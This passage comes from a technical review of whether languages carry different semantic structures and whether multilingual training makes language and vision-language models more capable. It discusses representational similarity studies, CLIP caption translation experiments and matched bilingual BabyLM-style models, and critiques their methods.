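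Their method, representational similarity analysis, is a full-scale version of the comparison of ranked colour pairs:

1. The encoder processes the word for each of the 196 concepts in one language, on its own and without a sentence. The average of its last-layer hidden states represents the word.
2. The researchers subtract the language's average from all of its words, as Mathewson did.
3. They compute the cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the cosine similarity) for every pair of concepts, such as "fire" and "water". This gives 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 numbers per language.
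4. They rank these pairs from closest to farthest, and do the same for a second language.
5. They correlate the two rankings and subtract the result from 1.

The dissimilarity between languages $i$ and $j$ is therefore

$$d_{ij}=1-\rho_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the rank correlation. Two languages with identical rankings have a dissimilarity of 0, and two with unrelated rankings have a dissimilarity of 1. In the invented example of three colours in English and Russian, where the correlation was 0.5, it would also be 0.5.

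Over all 3,240 pairs of languages, the average dissimilarity in mBERT was 0.910, so the rank correlation was only about 0.09. On this measure, the basic concepts that are close together in one language do very little to predict which are close together in another. The agreement is still greater than chance. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times, every shuffle gave a higher dissimilarity than the real labels, in each encoder and each group of concepts.

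| Group of concepts | Number | Dissimilarity in mBERT | Correlation in mBERT | Dissimilarity in XLM-R | Correlation in XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociocultural | 59 | 0.874 | 0.126 | 0.922 | 0.078 |
| Grammar and function | 21 | 0.892 | 0.108 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Biological core | 67 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.932 | 0.069 |
| Nature and motion | 49 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| All concepts | 196 | 0.910 | 0.090 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

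In both encoders, sociocultural concepts agreed most across languages and concepts of nature and motion agreed least. The two middle groups ranked in a different order in each encoder.

Concepts were more similar between more closely related languages. Wang and colleagues measured relatedness by how similar the basic words of two languages sound. For each standard deviation of extra distance on this measure, dissimilarity rose by 0.022 to 0.026 in mBERT, depending on the group of concepts, and by 0.016 to 0.021 in XLM-R. These increases are small, but in mBERT they are about a quarter of the total correlation of 0.09. Geographical distance had a consistent effect only on the sociocultural concepts, which were less similar the farther apart the languages were.

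### Are concrete meanings more alike?

Wang and colleagues seem to contradict Lewis and colleagues. Rivers, animals and trees are among the most concrete concepts, but their meanings varied more across the 81 languages than those of sociocultural concepts did.

Much of the conflict comes from the name "sociocultural", which suggests abstract meanings such as justice or democracy, the kind that Lewis and colleagues expected to vary. The group actually contains colours, numerals, times, tools, actions and physical properties, with words such as *green*, *four*, *long* and *sharp*. Many of these are concrete, and the numerals belong to the tightly organised systems that agreed most across languages in the study by Thompson and colleagues. The nature group includes verbs of movement, and verbs were among the words that agreed least in that study. Body parts, another concrete domain, are in neither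 group.

Wang and colleagues' checks support part of this explanation. When they moved 22 of their original 207 concepts to different groups, including the numerals one to four to the grammar group, the gap between the sociocultural and nature groups shrank from 0.050 to 0.038 in mBERT and from 0.055 to 0.035 in XLM-R. Some of the gap remained, so those four numerals can't fully explain it. Group size also matters, but with 21 randomly chosen concepts from each group, the sociocultural group still stayed ahead of nature in about 90% of samples.

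The two studies also define domains differently. Lewis and colleagues used an algorithm to group words that lie close together, so their clusters were necessarily compact. A group that contains both *green* and *four* is not compact, so agreement within it can't be compared with agreement within a cluster. The newer study doesn't contradict the claim that languages differ most in how they connect distant domains, but it does make it risky to generalize that meanings are similar across languages for nature and different for culture, or the reverse.

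### Noise, spelling and grammar

The correlation of 0.09 may not be strong evidence that languages organise meaning differently. Poor measurement also lowers correlations, and there are several reasons to think that it did here.

Both encoders are several years old and were trained to process text in context, not single words. In Mathewson's translation model, placing words in a sentence nearly doubled the separation between concepts before any averages were subtracted. A word on its own also carries all its meanings at once. For example, Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week", which changes its neighbours for reasons that have little to do with how Hungarians think of the number.

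The quality of the representations is also uneven. Wang and colleagues dropped Javanese because more than half of its words had identical representations, and "moon" and "star" because the representations of the Thai words were all zeros. Their checks caught these extreme cases, but a language that an encoder had learned badly would stay in the data and look as if it had an unusual structure.

Statistics offers a rough way to see how large the effect could be. If $q_i$ is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same language, then

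$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_i\,q_j}$$

If $q$ were 0.3 for both languages, an observed correlation of 0.09 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.3. Thompson and colleagues' comparison of English with English gives an estimate of $q$ for their method of 0.53, which is far from perfect. The shuffled labels in the study of 81 languages give a baseline for no agreement, but judging how far 0.09 is from full agreement would also require an estimate of $q$ for the two encoders.

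Using the last layer for the main results probably lowers agreement further, because languages have separated again by that point, according to the three-stage account. In a supplementary analysis of mBERT, the sociocultural dissimilarity fell from 0.865 at the input to 0.828 in the sixth and seventh layers, but even there the correlation was only 0.17.

The effect of relatedness could come from shared spelling rather than meaning. Related languages have similar words, and an encoder splits similar spellings into the same pieces. Dutch and Afrikaans would therefore look alike even if the encoder captured nothing about what their words mean. The supplementary analysis suggests that spelling could account for most of the effect for the sociocultural concepts. The effect was already 0.030 at mBERT's input, before any layer had processed the words, and it never rose above 0.037 in the next seven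 layers.

Grammar can also look like meaning, as Kann's study shows. It started from a well-known claim that a noun's gender affects how people think of the object. The German word for "key" is masculine and the Spanish word is feminine. In an experiment described in 2003 by the psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues, German speakers called keys "hard", "heavy" and "jagged", while Spanish speakers called them "beautiful", "elegant" and "fragile". Two attempts to repeat the experiment failed. Kann argued that if the claim is true, people should also write about masculine and feminine objects differently, and a program should be able to guess a noun's gender from the words around it.

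Kann tested whether a classifier could guess the grammatical gender of nouns for lifeless objects from Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Spanish, French, Russian and Hebrew. Other words can reveal a noun's gender, as the feminine article and adjective do in Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key"). Kann removed these clues by converting every word to its dictionary form. With the original text, the classifier was up to 30 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the more common gender. With the converted text, it was never significantly better than that rule. This is evidence against one relativist claim, that grammatical gender affects how people describe things in general. The test could have missed an effect limited to a few nouns, and it didn't cover differences in vocabulary, such as Russian having two words where English has one.

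The first half of the result is just as relevant to language models, which learn from text that includes grammatical endings. In such a model, the Spanish word for "key" may well be closer to other feminine nouns than the English word is to the English words for the same things. That would be a difference in semantic structure, as this report uses the term, but it would come from articles and adjectives and need not reflect any difference in what people believe about keys.

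The learners' essays are the best answer to these objections because their spelling, grammar and word list are all English. But about 1,100 short essays per language is very little text for learning embeddings, and differences between the groups could come from the writers' schooling and surroundings rather than their native languages. A model would learn these differences whatever their source, but only those that come from the language itself would support linguistic relativity.

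### From separate texts to one model

Texts in different languages therefore probably contain partly different structures of meaning, though the differences are smaller than the raw numbers suggest. The view applies to today's language models only if these differences survive when a single network learns from all the texts together.

Thompson, Lewis, Fu and their colleagues gave each language its own set of embeddings, so nothing in the training could have merged them. Their results therefore can't show that differences between languages survive when one model learns them together. The encoders that Wang and colleagues studied did learn their languages together. Among the large comparisons, they provide the most direct evidence that the differences survive, but that evidence is also the most vulnerable to bad measurement.

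There is good reason to expect some differences between languages to survive, because a model predicts Russian text less accurately if it can't distinguish *goluboy* (light blue) from *siniy* (dark blue). Training therefore discourages merging the two completely. But the model could separate them only in its last layers and still have a single concept of blue in the concept space that its languages share.

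A small simulation suggests that a shared name can strongly merge the representations of different colours. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) compared a network that learned colours without names with one that learned them with Russian-style names, which were different for shades of blue but identical for shades of green. With the names, the average number of units that responded to more than one green rose from 6 to almost 16, while the number specific to a single blue rose only from 26 to 29. If large language models behave similarly, a mostly English training mixture might merge the two blues more than its Russian text separates them.

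## The view that variety of languages makes models more capable

If languages carry partly different structures of meaning, a model that learns many of them might pick up something useful from each. Some researchers expect such a model to do better even on tasks in English. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Languages differ in what people write in them and in how they divide up meaning.
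2. A model that learns from several languages therefore learns things it would not learn from the same amount of text in one.
3. The model can use what it learned from one language when it works in another.
4. These gains outweigh the losses from seeing less of each language and from having to fit them all into one network.

If all four premises hold, a model that learns from many languages is more capable than a model of the same size that learns from one. Few people dispute the first premise, but the other three are contested. The second might be true for three reasons.

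### Three ways variety could help

The simplest explanation is that other languages supply more text, including facts that English text lacks. For example, Japanese websites probably contain more information about the *kiji*, a pheasant that is Japan's national bird, than English ones do. If this explanation is right, models should improve on topics that other languages cover better, and should improve more when English text is scarce. The explanation doesn't require the model to learn any particular semantic structure.

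A second possibility is that having to cover many languages with limited capacity forces a model to form more abstract concepts, which requires semantic structures that the languages share. A single concept of a mill that has to fit 100 languages depends less on how any one of them uses the word, and may be a better basis for reasoning. If so, the model should improve even when the added text only translates English text it already has. The gains should be larger for unrelated languages, because with a related one the model can rely more on similar words and grammar.

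Only the third mechanism requires the model to learn different semantic structures from different languages. Languages mark different distinctions, and a model that has learned them all could use each one where it helps. Turkish verbs, for example, can mark whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it, which might help a model keep track of how reliable its information is. If this mechanism is at work, the gains should appear only on tasks where the distinction matters, and only when the training text includes a language that marks it.

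A higher benchmark score is compatible with all three. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare training on the added language with training on other text the model could have learned from instead.

| Text added to the English instead | Explanation ruled out if the other language helps more |
|---|---|
| The same amount of fresh English | More text of any kind helps |
| The same amount of computer code | Any text unlike ordinary English helps |
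| The same foreign text, translated into English | Only the facts and topics help |
| A closely related language | Any second language helps equally |

The third row separates the first mechanism from the other two. Researchers can isolate the second by translating English text the model already has, which adds a language but no facts, and comparing the effect of training on the translations with that of training on English paraphrases of the same text. The best comparison for the third is between two languages about equally distant from English, only one of which draws the distinction.

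The results of a comparison also depend on what is held fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their bilingual models with English-only models that had seen the same amount of English, and with English-only models trained for the same total number of steps. The first comparison tests whether adding a language changes anything, and the second tests whether it does more than extra English would.

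In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) applied several of these controls to models with up to 124 million parameters. They generated 100 million words of English dialogue and translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. Bilingual models were trained on 50 million words of English and 50 million of another language. On tests of English grammar and word similarity, they scored about the same as a model trained on only the 50 million words of English, even when the Spanish words were in random order. But doubling the amount of English barely raised these scores either, so the tests had little chance of detecting an effect from any mechanism.

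### Facts that stay in one language

The third premise can be tested directly. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added texts that state these facts to the training data of bilingual models, up to 1,000 times in each language, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. To the results they fitted the equation

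$$\text{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

Here $\text{acc}_A$ is the accuracy on a fact when the question is in language A, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are how many times the model was trained on that fact in languages A and B. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much training on a fact in B helps with questions in A, relative to training on it in A. At 100%, training on a fact in Arabic would help with an English question as much as training on it in English.

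The measured rate was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters, and 1.9% for English and Russian. With 7 billion parameters it was 5.9%, so the model would need about 17 texts in the other language to gain as much as from one in the language of the question. Despite these low rates, the bilingual models predicted text slightly better than models trained on one language's half of the data, so better prediction is poor evidence that a model can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in the other.

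In another experiment relevant to the second mechanism, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. The word "bicycle" had different numbers in the two copies, and nothing marked them as the same word. Merging the copies would have saved a great deal of capacity, but the exchange rate was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which is effectively zero. In effect, the model learned English separately from each copy. The token embeddings of the two copies had similar structures, but matching tokens were not in matching positions.

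Limited capacity is thus not enough to force a model to share. The rate was only 8.6% when the two copies had a fifth of each token's embedding in common, but it rose to 82.7% when they had half in common. Real languages have some tokens in common, such as names and numerals, which may help sharing begin.

These results may be consistent with the shared concepts that Körner and colleagues found early in the training of EuroLLM, despite seeming to conflict with them. Körner and colleagues studied common nouns, which appear constantly in training text. A model may well have one concept of a bicycle for all its languages and still fail to connect it with Cultramive when the question is in Arabic.

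### Pictures with captions from other languages

Some of the best direct evidence for the argument comes from models that connect images with text. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to represent a picture and its caption with similar lists of numbers. CLIP can then classify a new photograph by finding which of several descriptions has the list most similar to the photograph's.

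The data came from DataComp, a collection of 128 million captioned images from the web, about a third of them with English captions. Builders of training sets usually use an existing model to score how well each picture matches its caption, and keep only the best matches. Such filters tend to favour English, which raises its share of the data. Nguyen and colleagues translated every caption into English with a small version of NLLB-200 before applying the filter. Pairs with captions originally in other languages made up 42% of the top-scoring fifth of the collection when the filter used the untranslated captions, and 57% when it used the translations.

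Translating a caption into English removes the foreign words but keeps the picture and most of the caption's content. A model trained on the translations still gets pictures of a Japanese pheasant or a Turkish waterside house, but with only English words for them. Where Russian has two words for blue, the translation may have only one. If the model still improves, the cause is more likely what people photograph and write about than the distinctions in their languages.

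All the models in this table saw 128 million examples during training, with repeats. Scores are percentages.

| Training captions | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | Retrieval | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 16.0 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Original languages | 25.6 | 31.6 | 28.2 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| Same images as the row above, captions translated | 25.6 | 30.4 | 26.8 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
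| Translated before filtering | 25.6 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Original and translated sets combined | 51.2 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

ImageNet tests whether a model can name what is in a photograph, retrieval tests whether it can match pictures with captions, and GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from six regions of the world. Translating captions before filtering raised the ImageNet score by 1.3 points over an equally large set with the original captions. This is surprising because the change replaced English material with foreign material, while ImageNet favours English-speaking countries, with more than half of its images coming from the United States and Great Britain.

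The English-only set did worst, but it was also much smaller, so its scores may reflect quantity as well as variety. The third row is a more useful control because it translates the captions without choosing new images. This lowered every score, so translated English is not itself an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also tried keeping the newly chosen images and replacing their captions with ones written by a captioning model. The ImageNet score fell from 32.9 to 28.3, though retrieval rose from 29.6 to 35.0. Foreign images alone therefore don't explain the gain on ImageNet, but the captioning model had seen few multilingual examples and may have described foreign scenes badly.

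With ten times as much training, the translated and original sets both averaged 41.4 across 38 tasks. The translated set still led on ImageNet, 42.7 to 41.4, and combining the two sets raised the scores to 45.6 on ImageNet and 43.5 on average. Foreign material seems to work better as an addition to English material than as a replacement for it.

Part of the gain may have come from the quality of the data rather than its variety. A filter that favours English probably judges Japanese captions poorly, so translating them first may have helped it pick better pairs.

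Translation also doesn't separate content from language completely. *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages* compares captions in seven languages and finds that sets covering several languages tend to describe pictures more richly than sets in one language. If what speakers mention depends partly on their language, some of that influence survives translation, as do individual phrases. For example, one French caption in the DataComp collection is for a phone case with the snowman from the film *Frozen*, which is called *La Reine des neiges* in French. The English translation has "Snow Queen" instead of "Frozen".

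### What later work found

The benefits do not extend to every skill. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model from Nguyen and colleagues and a CLIP model trained on English captions performed on four kinds of reasoning about pictures.

| Task | English captions | With translated captions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 30.6 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
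| Counting | 43.4 | 23.3 | 11.1 |
| Before or after an event | 58.5 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Negation | 11.5 | 15.5 | 25.0 |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. For example, whatever their language, someone captioning a photo of a crowd at a match writes that they are at the game and doesn't count the people. This plausibly limits what variety can add. However, the comparison is not a fair test of that limit, because the English model had seen at least 3 billion examples, compared with at most 1.28 billion in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The counting questions also came from the English model's training collection.

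Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, found that training only on English pairs makes such models worse at understanding other cultures and disadvantages poorer communities. They also found that scores on popular benchmarks do not reflect this loss and can even improve. Training on a variety of languages may therefore have benefits that tests like ImageNet do not measure.

In text-only training, translated foreign material has not yet worked better than native English. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English translated from 24 languages, one source language per model. All of them were worse at predicting native English than a model trained on the same amount of native text. With a gigabyte of text, perplexity on a sample of English web pages was 15.3 for the native model and 21.0 for the best of the others,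 trained on translated Swedish. The native model also scored higher on grammar, but only by 75.4% to 74.4%.

Kunz's translations carried recognisable traces of their source languages, which is another reason not to treat translation as a clean control. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports a better result for translations from the same collection, with models trained on them performing about as well as those trained on ordinary English web text. Neither result shows what happens when translated text is added to native English, the combination that worked best for images.

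### The same problems in up to ten languages

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) studied post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model particular tasks. They used three Qwen-3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and two Gemma-3 models (1 and 4 billion). One task was solving school-level math word problems. The other was calling an API, which means choosing the right software function for a user's request and filling in its inputs. For each task, they trained each model on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages, for a total of 220 training runs.

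Each mixture had the same examples translated into each of its languages, with 10,000 examples per language for mathematics and 3,174 for API calls. The tests were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the only one of these that was in none of the mixtures. This table gives the median gain in percentage points from adding one other language to English.

| Language of the test | API calls | Mathematics | Comparisons in which two languages beat English alone |
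|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% |
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| A language not in the mixture | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% |

Gains in the added language are expected, so the gains in English matter more for the argument, and they are small. The mathematics test has 250 problems, so 3.4 points is eight or nine more correct answers. A difference of that size could be luck in a single run, but that is less likely given that models trained on two languages did better in three-quarters of the comparisons.

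As the number of languages grew, scores in the low-resource languages kept rising, while scores in the high-resource languages levelled off without falling. Across all runs, Dhaliwal and colleagues separated the effect of the number of languages from that of having the test language in the mixture. They estimate that going from one language to ten adds about 3.6 points, while including the test language adds about 9.

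Models trained on six or nine other languages, with no examples in a given high-resource language, did at least as well in that language as models trained on it and one other. For low-resource languages, models more often needed examples in the language itself.

The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, was the exception. Its scores on API calls improved with up to four training languages when tested in high-resource languages, and up to five in low-resource ones, then fell slightly as more were added. Its mathematics scores did not decline this way, nor did the larger models' scores on either task.

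The examples were translations of one another, so the added languages brought no new problems, and new facts cannot explain the improvement. Different distinctions are also an unlikely explanation, since school arithmetic hardly depends on how a language divides up colours or events. More abstract concepts could explain it, but so could extra practice. A ten-language mixture contains ten times as many examples as an English one, and Dhaliwal and colleagues let each model train until it stopped improving instead of fixing the total amount of training. Ten English paraphrases of each problem might have helped just as much. The models had also learned many languages in pretraining, so the study does not show how variety would affect a model trained from scratch.

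### Two rival views

According to one rival view, languages compete for capacity. Each has its own words, grammar and spelling, and a model of fixed size has to lose something else to represent them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality per language the curse of multilinguality. The abstraction mechanism also assumes limited capacity but predicts the opposite result. The outcome depends on whether the model loses duplicate concepts, which would be harmless, or useful detail. The capacity view predicts both the decline in Qwen-3 0.6B and its absence in larger models.

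Adding more of one language sometimes harms a model's performance in others only because it leaves less training time for them. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a high share of English harmed performance in other languages when the total amount of text was fixed, but not when the English was added to an unchanged amount of other text.

The other rival view is that variety helps only by adding data. Its supporters can cite *Mix, Don't Tune*, in which Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated many times, with or without added English. Adding English lowered prediction loss in Arabic as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic text, and raised accuracy on science questions in Arabic as much as having 2 to 13 times as much. But the smallest model, which could learn from the repeated Arabic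 without overfitting, did best without English. Adding a language seems to help most when text in the target language is scarce, which is rarely the case for English.

Jeha and colleagues think the larger gain in accuracy comes from knowledge that the Arabic text lacked. This is compatible with the very low exchange rates for facts, because their largest model could draw on about 87 billion tokens of English, over 400 times the amount of distinct Arabic text. Even a small fraction of what it learned from the English could raise its accuracy.

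The quality of the added text matters as well as the amount. *ÜberWeb* (2026) trained bilingual models that paired English with each of 13 other languages, then selected the non-English text more carefully while leaving the English text unchanged. English benchmark scores rose for 12 of the 13 languages, with an average relative gain of 1.2%. Both versions of each model were trained on the same two languages, so variety can't explain the difference.

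The results of the image experiments are harder to attribute to more data, because the translated set beat the original one with the same number of pairs and the same amount of training. Someone who favors that explanation could reply that the useful variety was in the places and objects, and that English speakers living in Japan or Turkey could have supplied it too. To rebut this, a study would have to show that text helps more in its original language than in a good English translation.

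## Does learning a second language change the concepts of the first?

Comparing published models can't show whether learning Russian changes how a model arranges English concepts such as light and dark blue. Models that have learned Russian usually also differ from those that haven't in their English text, size, tokenizer, amount of training and random starting point, and any of these can change how a model arranges concepts. Isolating the effect of a language requires models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a set of such models in the most direct test so far.

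### Forty matched models

The 40 models are 12-layer transformers with 310 million parameters, and they all have the same tokenizer and training settings. The main comparison is between models trained only on English and models trained on English together with Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The training text comes from BabyBabelLM, which has about 100 million tokens per language. It contains the kind of material that children hear and read, such as conversations with caregivers, children's books and film subtitles.

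Every bilingual model trained for 3,000 steps, or about 98 million tokens, alternating between equal blocks of English and the other language. Mukherjee and colleagues compared these models with English-only models at 1,500 steps and at 3,000 steps. At 1,500 steps, an English-only model has trained on as much English as the bilingual one, but for half as many steps. At 3,000 steps, it has trained for as many steps, but on twice as much English. They ran each comparison once with the same English documents for both models and once with no documents in common.

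| What the two models have in common | Steps of the English-only model | Steps of the bilingual model | English documents | Median difference beyond seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 English | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 English | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | Different | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 English | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | Same | 0.53 |
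| Total training | 3,000 English | 1,500 English, 1,500 other | Different | 0.32 |

The last column is the median over the eight languages. A value of 0 would mean that adding a language makes no more difference than changing the random starting point.

### Placing a wedding dress between white and red

To get these numbers, Mukherjee and colleagues chose 1,000 English concepts from areas such as food, kinship, religion, clothing and law. They also wrote 50 contrasts, including white–red, tea–coffee and individualism–collectivism, and fixed them before looking at any results. For each pair of models, the procedure is then as follows:

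1. Fit a rotation from model A to model B on 3,000 common English words that are not among the 1,000 concepts. This is orthogonal Procrustes, which has an exact solution. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two models' numbers for these words and $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_A^{\top}X_B$, the best choice is $W^{\star}=UV^{\top}$.
2. In each model, draw an arrow from one end of a contrast to the other, such as from "white" to "red", and scale it to length 1. Call it $u$.
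3. Multiply each concept's list of numbers $x_w$ by the arrow, entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is the concept's position on the contrast, which is called its projection.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two models' positions over all concepts:

$$D=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\langle x_w^{A},u^{A}\rangle-\langle x_w^{B},u^{B}\rangle\right|$$

5. Subtract the average $D$ between English-only models that differ only in their random starting point.

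Here is an example with two dimensions and invented numbers.

| | English-only model | English-only model after a quarter turn | Bilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| river | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| white | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| wedding dress | (−0.6, 1) | (−1, −0.6) | (−1, −0.1) |

The common words "table" and "river" show that a quarter turn maps the first model onto the second. After the turn, the arrow from white to red is (0, 1) in both models. The wedding dress is at −0.6 in the English-only model, fairly close to white, and at −0.1 in the bilingual one, almost halfway to red. If two English-only models typically differ by 0.4, then 0.1 of this 0.5 difference might be due to the second language.

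The quarter turn has no effect on this answer. Before it, the English-only model's arrow is (1, 0) and the wedding dress is already at −0.6. A rotation turns the concept and the arrow together, so the position stays the same:

$$\langle xW,uW\rangle = xWW^{\top}u^{\top}=\langle x,u\rangle$$

The first step is therefore unnecessary for this measure. Zada and colleagues did need a rotation for their three BERT models, because they compared the lists entry by entry. Mukherjee and colleagues get 0.386 whether they fit the rotation to token embeddings or to hidden states, and they treat this as a sign of robustness, but any rotation would have given the same result. It also makes no difference that they fitted the rotation on other words. The comparison itself is still valid.

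### How far the concepts moved

In all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four settings), the hidden states of a bilingual model and an English-only model differed more than those of two English-only models with different seeds. The excess averaged 0.386 in the comparisons with shared documents. It was only 0.014 in the token embeddings, rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. It was already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 steps.

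Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 100 common words for physical things, including body parts, as a control. If a second language mainly changes concepts that cultures see differently, such as weddings or democracy, these words should have moved less, but they moved more, by 0.483 in the hidden states and 0.075 in the token embeddings. The appendix therefore describes the effect as a general change in representations, not a specifically cultural one.

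This removes one reason for thinking that the models picked up cultural associations from the added text. It also makes other explanations more plausible, since anything that disturbs the English representations as a whole would shift those of words like *elbow* as well as words like *wedding*. An effect of meaning is still possible, because languages also divide up the body in different ways. Russian *ruka*, for example, covers both the hand and the arm.

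Some concepts moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model had learned with English, and Mukherjee and colleagues give twelve examples. Opposite movements are likely if each language brings its own associations, but they are also likely by chance. If the direction were random and independent for each language, all eight models would move a concept the same way only once in 128 times.

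### Small differences between noisy models

The excess of 0.386 in hidden states can't be compared directly with the 0.014 in token embeddings, because the two are on different scales. Hidden states contain larger numbers, so positions computed from them differ more between models whatever the cause, including the random seed. Two English-only models differ by 2.26 in their hidden states after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, compared with 0.11 and 0.15 in their token embeddings.

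Relative to these baselines, the second language adds about 14% in the hidden states and 11% in the token embeddings. Which increase is larger depends on the comparison. In reruns with equal amounts of English, the second language added 8% in the hidden states and about 20% in the token embeddings. With equal total training, it added 11% and 3%, respectively. The claim that a second language changes processing in context much more than it changes the input is therefore weaker than it seems.

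The other two measures in the study are less sensitive to scale. Disagreement about the cosine similarities between pairs of concepts rose by 0.042 in the hidden states and 0.014 in the token embeddings. This measure is the closest to semantic structure because it compares concepts with one another and needs no hand-written contrasts. Disagreement on the third measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, rose less in the hidden states (0.015) than in the token embeddings (0.029).

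The neighbours in these small models are unstable even without a second language. On a scale where 1 means no neighbours in common, two English-only models trained from different seeds score 0.772 in the hidden states, and an English-only and a bilingual model score 0.787. Learning Chinese or French barely adds to the disagreement. Disagreement is almost total for "vegan", "bamboo" and "espresso", which are probably rare in text for children. It is lowest for odd phrases such as "extended mother" and "extended father", which may be neighbours in every model only because they share a word.

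Random seeds matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, but the smaller ones never reached the last phase. Content words, the kind that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, also converged less reliably than function words such as "the". Repeating Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with larger models would probably reduce the variation between seeds, making a small effect of language easier to see.

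With the present baseline, the effect is hard to tell from noise in any single case. The differences between pairs of English-only models have a standard deviation of 0.18 after 1,500 steps, about the same as the median excess in the comparisons with equal English. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model per bilingual condition, so it is unclear whether the same concepts would shift in the same direction in a second Chinese–English model. All 32 values are positive, which is better evidence, but they are not independent because the eight languages in each comparison seem to share one English-only model. If that model was unusual, all eight differences would be too large.

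The comparisons with different documents also indicate how noisy the results are. Using different English text should, if anything, make two models less alike, but with equal total training it lowered the median excess from 0.53 to 0.32.

### What else could have moved them

Even if the excess is real, the other language's meanings may not have caused it. In the comparison with equal English, which has the smallest excess, the bilingual model trained for twice as long. Doubling the training length raised the disagreement between English-only models by 42%, so an excess of 7 or 8% could come from longer training rather than from Chinese or French. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the peak in the middle layers remains when they scale all the lists of numbers to the same length, so growth in that length does not explain the peak.

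The comparison with equal total training has the opposite problem. The English-only model was trained on twice as much English, so it may simply have learned the concepts better.

No English-only model can match a bilingual one in both total training and amount of English, because part of the bilingual model's training is in the other language. A researcher would have to replace that part with something else, such as computer code or the other language's words in random order. If 1,500 steps of code moved English concepts as far as 1,500 steps of Chinese, the cause would be the interruption of English and not anything about Chinese. Adding legal or scientific English would test whether any unfamiliar kind of text has the effect. Comparing the English-only models already saved after 1,500 and 3,000 steps would show how far concepts move when only the amount of English changes, and would require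 no new training.

The order of the training text could matter too. Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (*Beetle*, 2026) trained 285 bilingual models with 125 million parameters, most of which learned another language first and English later. When training on English began, the loss on sentences in the first language rose abruptly and then partly fell back. The rise was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models on alternating blocks of two languages, so if the last block before the measurement was not in English, some of the difference might be a similar temporary effect.

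The contrasts are also rough measures. Mukherjee and colleagues built each one from a single pair of words, whereas *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* used ten pairs, and they did not check the contrasts against human ratings. Some of their pairs, such as lotus–rose and script–image, are not really opposites. An arrow from "lotus" to "rose" reflects everything that distinguishes the two words in a given model, including accidents of training.

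### Matched models with the missing controls

Zeng and colleagues ran one of the missing controls by training some of their small models on shuffled Spanish. They also tried strings of random characters, and trained three models per condition. This table shows the results in English. All the models except the first used the same tokenizer.

| Training text | Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | Perplexity |
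|---|---|---|
| 50 million words of English | 0.55 | 2.69 |
| The same amount of English, plus Spanish | 0.55 | 2.61 |
| The same amount of English, plus shuffled Spanish words | 0.55 | 2.67 |
| The same amount of English, plus random characters | 0.53 | 2.67 |

Two models can correlate equally well with human ratings and still arrange many words differently, so the equal scores are compatible with the movements that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The equal scores do suggest that these movements have little effect on how well a model captures English meanings, at least at this scale.

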